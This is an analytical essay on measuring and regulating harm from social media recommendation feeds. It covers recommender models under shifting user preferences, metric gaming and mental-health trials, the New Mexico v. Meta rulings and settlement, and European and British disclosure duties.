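Recommendations can also lead to harm that happens somewhere else. A platform might never show tips on starving oneself, but a user whose interest in dieting has grown there may go looking for them. Chee, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, model this case. Their platform recommends only harmless items, and each user either clicks on one or finds something on their own, which may be harmful. The platform tries to maximize:

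chance of a click − λ × chance of harm

The chance of harm is the chance that the user doesn't click, multiplied by the chance that what they find instead is harmful. If tastes never change, the second chance is the same whatever the platform recommends, so the platform can reduce harm only by getting more clicks. The best feed is therefore the one that maximizes clicks, however large the harm penalty λ is, and a company could add the penalty to its formula and end up with the same feed as before.

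Ranking by a harm measure has different effects if people come to like what they watch. In the model, a user's tastes after each choice are a weighted average of their original tastes, their current tastes and the item they just chose. Suppose a platform can recommend weight-loss videos or swimming videos, and the weight-loss videos eventually make the user more likely to seek out harmful material.

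| | Weight-loss videos | Swimming videos |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Chance that a self-chosen item is harmful | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Chance of harm | 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.060 | 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025 |
| Objective if λ = 1 | 0.74 | 0.725 |
| Objective if λ = 2 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

With λ at 2, the platform chooses the swimming videos even though they get fewer clicks. If it wrongly assumed that the 0.10 applied to both, it would choose the weight-loss videos at any λ.

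Chee and colleagues' method calculates how a small change in the recommendations would alter the user's eventual tastes, and uses this to adjust the feed. A more obvious approach is for the platform to pick the best feed for the user's present tastes, see how those tastes change, and repeat. They prove that this can do arbitrarily badly, because at each step the platform again treats tastes as fixed and just maximizes clicks.

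The researchers tested their method in simulations with real film ratings, counting a film as harmful if it had a "severe" rating for something like violence or drug use. For science fiction, the method had a 3.7 percent chance of harm and an 81 percent chance of a click, compared with 5.4 percent and 75 percent for a system that treated tastes as fixed. This is encouraging, but the researchers assumed how fast tastes shift, and nobody has shown that real users' tastes follow their equations.

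### What happens to the measure

All of these methods turn a measurement into a target, so Goodhart's law applies. People who want an audience soon learn what the formula rewards. Until Facebook changed the rule in 2020, a comment of a single full stop counted as much as 15 likes, and people used such comments to push posts up the feed.

People can also game penalties. Facebook built a detector for "hate bait", posts that break no rule but attract hateful comments. Roose and colleagues report that the company used it on groups but not on pages. Guy Rosen, a Facebook executive, said that someone could fill a page with toxic comments to reduce its reach. Other people familiar with the decision said the policy team was worried about the effect on right-wing publishers. Whatever the reason, Rosen's objection applies to any harm measure that depends on how other people respond to a post.

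The posts a classifier misses also matter more once the platform uses it to rank the feed. Suppose a feed shows 1,000 hostile posts and a classifier detects 800 of them. The platform hides those 800, so the classifier now finds none in the feed, though 200 remain. If the people who wrote half the hidden posts then learn to rephrase their insults so that the classifier misses them, the feed will show 600 hostile posts. The classifier will still detect none, so the platform will measure a 100 percent drop in hostile posts when the actual drop is 40 percent.

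People labeling a random sample of views would find the 600. This check keeps working only if the company doesn't use the sample's results to train the classifier or to set bonuses for the staff who run it. Otherwise, the sample would become a target as well.

A count of harm can also fall because people use the platform less. In a large experiment reported in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), users shared fewer toxic posts. The paper attributes more of the drop to users viewing fewer posts than to their becoming less likely to share toxic ones. Reporting toxic shares per post viewed alongside the total would separate the two effects.

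Even an accurate measure of harm can improve while users' mental health gets worse. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports another six-week trial, with 664 people on Facebook, X and Reddit. Hiding toxic content raised symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.10. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. One control group had a similar number of non-toxic posts hidden at random, and its members' mental health didn't change, so losing posts doesn't in itself explain the result.

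The most likely explanation in the data is loneliness, which rose by 0.34 standard deviations. A rude post may come from a friend or a political ally, and hiding it means the user misses some of what the people around them are talking about. The harm was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary users than from celebrities and organizations. It was close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where discussions center more on topics than on personal ties.

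This is one fairly small trial. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge found almost no average effect on well-being, although its rankers mostly reordered or added posts. Hiding hateful posts may also protect people other than the reader, such as the minorities those posts target, which a survey of readers' moods can't detect. But a company that tracked only toxicity would have recorded the 2026 trial as a success. The researchers suggest treating friends' posts more leniently than posts from influencers and institutions, or covering toxic posts with a label and letting users decide whether to look.

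## What courts and regulators make platforms measure and disclose

Platforms run most of the experiments that could show how a feed affects people, and they decide which results to publish. Courts and regulators have begun to limit that choice. So far they have mostly made companies describe risks and report on safeguards, and they have seldom specified which harms to measure.

### New Mexico v. Meta

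New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023, after state investigators posed as children on its apps and recorded the sexual messages they received. The first trial was about whether Meta had misled the public. According to CBS News' *New Mexico jury finds Meta violated consumer protection law*, jurors used a checklist of things the state said Meta had failed to disclose, including the prevalence of content about teen suicide and the role of algorithms in promoting sensational or harmful posts. The issue was whether Meta had told people what it knew, regardless of whether the posts broke its rules.

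In March 2026 the jury found that Meta had committed 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million. The judge had told jurors to base the number of violations on how many New Mexicans under 18 used the platform because they hadn't been properly informed of the risks, or would have stayed away if they had been. Lee (2026) reports in *One in three teens ‘experienced problematic use’ of Meta platforms* that the state had wanted more than $2 billion, based on $5,000 for each of an estimated 208,700 monthly users under 18 on each of two counts. The penalty therefore reflects how many people Meta misled and doesn't measure how badly the apps hurt them.

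Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard three weeks of evidence, without a jury, on whether Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares. In August he ruled that it had. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) requires Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, mostly for treating young people, and to change how Facebook and Instagram work for New Mexicans under 18.

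Meta's lawyers had compared the company to a polluting factory, arguing that a court could order it to stop polluting but could not shut it down. Biedscheid adopted the comparison, treating posts and ads as the factory's product and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as its pollution.

### What the order makes Meta measure

For an order about pollution, Biedscheid's requires few readings.

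| Requirement | What it would show |
|---|---|
| File compliance reports with the court every June and December for five years | Whether Meta has adopted the safeguards |
| Report the detection rate for new child sexual abuse material, within 30 days and then at least once a year | How well Meta finds one kind of forbidden content |
| Keep Meta's research library open to qualified outsiders | Whatever the researchers choose to study |
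| Show users a regular banner linking to Meta's transparency and safety pages | Nothing new, but existing figures become easier to find |

Meta doesn't have to survey users, publish its internal studies or estimate what teenagers see. The order sets a target only for the detection rate, which must improve by at least 5 percent by the end of the five years. If Meta detects 60 percent of this material now, that could mean reaching 63 percent or 65 percent, because the order doesn't specify whether the 5 percent is relative or in percentage points. It also doesn't include a method for counting the images Meta missed, which the company would have to estimate, for example from a random sample.

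The order also limits teenagers to 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined. Evidence at the trial showed that the top 1 percent of New Mexico's teenage Facebook users by time spent were on it for at least 290 minutes a day, or 145 hours in a 30-day month, so the cap would cut their use by more than a third. A compliance report could confirm that those teenagers stayed within the cap without showing whether they slept more or moved to TikTok.

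### Why the judge left the algorithm alone

New Mexico asked for changes to Meta's ranking. It also asked for a child safety monitor, paid for by Meta, who would investigate the company's internal systems and publish regular reports, according to Fortune (2026). Biedscheid refused both requests.

The judge called the requests about ranking "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable", and said they would interfere unreasonably with Meta's business. He also said they would probably violate the First Amendment, which protects speech, and Section 230, a federal law that generally shields platforms from liability for what users post. He did not order changes to autoplay or infinite scroll, for similar reasons and because Meta's competitors could have kept them. But he accepted that recommendations can create "harmful feedback loops", and ordered Meta to teach new teenage users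 how to reset the algorithm.

Biedscheid reasoned that a pollution monitor usually checks whether known pollutants are within satisfactory levels, whereas New Mexico wanted its monitor to choose the pollutants and the levels as well. The lack of an agreed harm measure therefore weakened the state's request. A request for a quarterly survey with fixed questions, or for the 99th percentile of teenagers' exposure to dieting posts, would have been less open to this objection.

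Sophia Choukas-Bradley, a psychologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was disappointed that the features remained. She told the Associated Press that they play a very important role in problematic use (ABC News, *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta*, 2026).

### Prevalence and internal research as evidence

Judge Biedscheid found that Meta's prevalence reports were hard to find and did not tell young users enough about the risks. He also cited Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness for the state, who testified that the reports measure Meta's ability to detect problems, not how common the problems are. That is true of counts of removed posts but not of prevalence, which is estimated from a random sample of views. A better reason for the judge's conclusion is that prevalence is an average and leaves out posts that Meta allows, so a 14-year-old can't learn from it how much material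 about self-harm people her age see.

Meta's internal research was more damaging. According to a 2022 presentation, 18.3 percent of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed behaviors associated with problematic use, and 7.4 percent used the app at hours when they were probably losing sleep. According to a 2023 presentation, teenagers "have worse integrity experiences than adults" and engagement played an especially large part in ranking their feeds. Lee reports that the state's lawyer told jurors Meta had also failed to disclose research in which one in three teenagers experienced problematic use. That is nearly double 18.3 percent, but both figures could be correct if the studies defined problematic use differently.

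According to the advocacy group Tech Oversight (2025), plaintiffs in the wider litigation also cite BEEF, an internal Instagram survey from 2021 in which more than 8 percent of 13- to 15-year-olds said they had seen someone harm themselves, or threaten to, on Instagram.

For the amount of harm, the judge relied on Zachary Ward, an expert in health science who analyzed a 2023 survey of New Mexico students. Ward estimated attributable fractions, the share of cases that would not exist without social media. A standard formula is:

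attributable fraction = p(R − 1) ÷ (1 + p(R − 1))

Here p is the share of people exposed, and R is their risk divided by the risk of people who aren't exposed. Suppose 80 percent of teenagers are heavy users and are 1.4 times as likely as others to have symptoms of depression. The fraction is 0.32 ÷ 1.32, or 24 percent. Ward's estimate for depression was 26 percent.

The formula assumes that social media causes all of the extra risk. If half of it arises because depressed teenagers spend more time on their phones, R should be 1.2 and the fraction drops to 14 percent. Ward adjusted for other factors in the survey, but a survey can't record everything that makes teenagers both unhappy and more likely to use social media heavily.

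The deactivation trials suggest a smaller number than Ward's. If 30 percent of people score above some threshold for depression and everyone's score improves by 0.09 standard deviations, as well-being did in the 2018 Facebook trial, about 27 percent remain above it, which reduces cases by a tenth rather than a quarter. The trials don't refute Ward, because they lasted only weeks and mostly studied adults who quit alone. But his figures cover all social media, so they don't isolate the effect of ranking.

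Meta's experts testified that studies do not definitively establish that social media harms mental health. Judge Biedscheid found their approach too restrictive and preferred to consider all the evidence together. He had to decide only whether Meta was a substantial cause of the nuisance, which is easier than determining how much its ranking contributed.

Lubin (2026) argues in *Why New Mexico v. Meta Matters* that the case was never mainly about typical users. He quotes a 2017 email in which Adam Mosseri said it "sounds like a lot" for 1.3 percent of Americans to spend at least 30 hours a week on Instagram. Lubin wants courts to judge companies by outcomes for the most affected users, but most of the order in the case concerns inputs such as notifications, banners and default settings.

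### Meta's defense, the appeals and a second verdict

Meta mainly argued that it had told everyone its safeguards were imperfect. "Meta disclosed this, it did not deceive anyone," its lawyer Kevin Huff told jurors (Poritz, 2026, *Meta Says Child Safety Isn't Guaranteed in New Mexico AG's Trial*). The company also accused the state of cherry-picking evidence and pointed to other causes of teenagers' distress. Biedscheid agreed that other platforms shared responsibility and reduced the fund accordingly.

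Meta has said it will appeal both the verdict and the August ruling. If it posts a bond, the five-year period for the safeguards and compliance reports pauses during the appeal. It can also ask to delay payment, but would owe interest if it lost, according to Newsday's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026).

In September 2026 a New Mexico jury found in a separate case that Meta had lied willfully on 26 occasions. Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* reports that the lies concerned data privacy, hate speech, misinformation and an investigation of app developers after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. It doesn't connect any of them to prevalence or other enforcement figures, so the verdict doesn't establish that Meta's published numbers were false.

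### The settlement with other states

Most other states settled with Meta on August 26, 2026. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) report in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that the company denied the allegations but agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion and change its apps for teenagers. New Mexico was not part of the deal.

The settlement goes further than Biedscheid's order in one respect. An independent auditor will assess both whether Meta has introduced the new safety features and how effective they are, according to The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Whether this produces a useful harm measure depends on what the auditor counts as effective. The auditor could count a break reminder as effective if teenagers see it, if they close the app or if they sleep longer.

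CyberInsider reports that Meta will also give data to an independent research foundation, but only from users who consent. In Meta's 2020 election studies, only 1.3 percent of the people who saw one invitation agreed to take part. If teenagers with the worst experiences consent at a different rate from others, the foundation's estimates will be biased.

The settlement is most precise about age checks. According to EFF (2026), a digital rights group, commercial tools may mistake at most 3 percent of 13- to 15-year-olds and 10 percent of 16- and 17-year-olds for adults. These errors also affect measures of harm, because a 15-year-old whom Meta classifies as an adult is left out of its statistics on teenagers. The terms that EFF describes include no similar limit on how many dieting posts a teenager may see.

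### Europe's duty to assess risks

The European Union's Digital Services Act has a broader scope than the American cases. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year, including harm to civic discourse and elections, to minors, and to people's physical and mental well-being. The assessment must cover how their recommendation systems contribute to these risks. Platforms must then reduce the risks they find, pay for an independent audit and publish reports on all of it. They must also offer a feed that isn't based on profiling the user.

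The law doesn't prescribe a measure for any of these risks, so companies choose their own. Chapman and Steinberg found that YouTube's assessment gives its violative view rate (the share of views that go to rule-breaking videos) but no measures of well-being, and that Snap withholds its figures on self-harm content. An assessment can therefore discuss mental well-being at length while publishing only a measure of rule-breaking content.

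Harm to civic discourse is even harder to measure, because people disagree about what damages it. A platform could at least report how much more hostility its ranked feed shows than a chronological one, as outside researchers did for Twitter.

In February 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breached the Digital Services Act, naming infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalized recommendation system. It said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it. TikTok rejected the finding. Other platforms can still use the Commission's examples as a guide to what to measure, since they already have the logs.

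Night-time minutes are an imperfect measure of lost sleep. They include the hour a teenager spends watching videos at 1 a.m. on a Saturday, though she may lose no sleep if she stays in bed until noon, and they leave out a teenager who lies awake upset by something she saw at 9 p.m. The figure is most useful as a warning that prompts the company to ask teenagers about their sleep.

### Britain's list of harmful content

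Britain's Online Safety Act mainly covers illegal content for adults, but for children it also covers some legal content. Platforms must prevent children from seeing pornography and posts that encourage suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and must protect them from a second category that includes bullying and violent content. The regulator, Ofcom, expects platforms with riskier recommendation systems to keep the first category out of children's feeds and make the second less prominent. Platforms must also consider features, such as autoplay, that affect how much children use a service.

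A list makes measurement easier because a company can estimate what share of the content British teenagers view falls into each category, as Meta does for content that breaks its own rules. In effect, Parliament has extended the rules to some content that platforms used to call borderline.

The British duty applies to listed categories of content, so it has the same limits as counting violations. A single video of a low-calorie lunch does not encourage an eating disorder, so a count of listed content could miss a feed with forty such videos. Political outrage is mostly outside the British categories, though European rules might require a platform to treat it as a risk to civic discourse. The European duty covers more of what people object to but is harder to check.

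### The "Better Feeds" proposals

Moehring and colleagues propose telling companies which studies to run as well as which risks to consider. Two members of their working group, Lubin and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, testified as experts in New Mexico. The group wrote its core proposals for American law and added others for countries with different legal systems.

| Companies would have to | Intended for |
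|---|---|
| Publish the data and weights used in ranking | US |
| Publish the measures they use to judge the teams that design feeds | US |
| Keep holdout groups for at least 12 months, continuously, and publish combined results that an outside auditor can check | US |
| Publish a representative sample of the public posts people see in a typical session | Elsewhere |
| Measure and publish total harms to at-risk groups | Elsewhere |

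X already publishes some of its ranking weights. They show why a jibe can rank above a photo of a garden, but not how many jibes people saw. A sample of typical sessions would help outsiders estimate this, because they could rate the posts for outrage or sensationalism themselves.

Publishing the measures a company sets for its product teams may reveal more about its priorities. Facebook's staff struggled to launch changes that lowered the company's "meaningful social interactions" metric, even when those changes also reduced harm. The public learned this only from leaked documents.

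The holdout proposal is the most ambitious, but it measures only the effects of new changes to the feed. Suppose a feed already reduces the average teenager's sleep by 20 minutes a night and the company changes nothing for a year. The holdout group and everyone else lose the same 20 minutes, so the published effect is zero. If new features cut sleep by another two minutes, the published effect is two minutes. To measure the full 20, the company would need a group with a different kind of feed or no feed at all.

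Large platforms have enough users to study vulnerable users separately. A single survey needs about 17,400 people per group to detect an effect of 0.03 standard deviations. If vulnerable teenagers were 5 percent of users, each group would need about 348,000 randomly chosen users to include that many of them. A study of that size is far beyond an academic budget, but it would involve only a tiny fraction of Instagram's users.

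Moehring and colleagues oppose making chronological feeds the standard remedy because they reward accounts that post constantly. They want minors' feeds to promote long-term value by default, and to be unpersonalized only when the company knows too little to do that. The American settlement instead gives teenagers the option of a chronological feed, which is easier for a court to verify.

### Free speech and trade secrets

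American companies can object that requiring them to publish a measurement compels speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made platforms report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation, reasoning that it forced companies to reveal opinions on contentious questions. A requirement to publish an outrage score would be vulnerable to the same argument. A requirement to publish a holdout result about hours of sleep should be easier to defend, since the company wouldn't have to say whose posts are hateful.

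Legal requirements can also put users' speech at risk. EFF points out that state attorneys general can now enforce Meta's rules on content for teenagers, including vague ones. Meta has used its rule on restricted goods to justify removing information about abortion medication. An official who dislikes posts on that subject could press the company to hide more of them, and a target for reducing views of "harmful" content would make hiding them look like progress. Publishing a measurement without a target creates less of this pressure, though bad press can have a similar effect.

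Trade secrecy justifies withholding some numbers more than others. If a platform published its ranking system's detailed weights, competitors could benefit and spammers could learn what the system rewards. But the share of teenagers' views that went to self-harm content reveals almost nothing about how the system works. European law lets companies remove confidential information from their published reports, so what the public learns depends largely on whether anyone challenges the removals.

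### The incentive not to measure

New Mexico used Meta's own research as evidence against it. Suppose two companies have equally harmful feeds, but only one asks teenagers whether the app keeps them awake. A jury may see that company's findings, while its competitor can truthfully say it has none. Meta had already stopped running the survey behind BEEF and ended Project Mercury. It said it ended Mercury because of the study's methods, and the evidence doesn't show how much legal risk influenced either decision.

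Publishing results promptly would protect a company against the charge that it hid them, but plaintiffs in a nuisance case could use published findings as easily as leaked ones. One argument for requiring every large platform to run holdout experiments is that no company could then gain an advantage by not measuring harm.

Companies could still comply by running studies too weak to detect harm. A survey with 390 people per group will miss an effect of 0.1 standard deviations about 70 percent of the time, so a company whose feed did that much harm could run one every year and truthfully report no significant harm in most years. To prevent this, a law would have to set the sample size, outcomes and questions, or have someone other than the company set them. Biedscheid's order is a small step in this direction because it lets university review boards, not Meta, decide which researchers may use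 the company's data library. That access lets outsiders study what is on the platforms, but it doesn't let them randomly assign people to a different feed.
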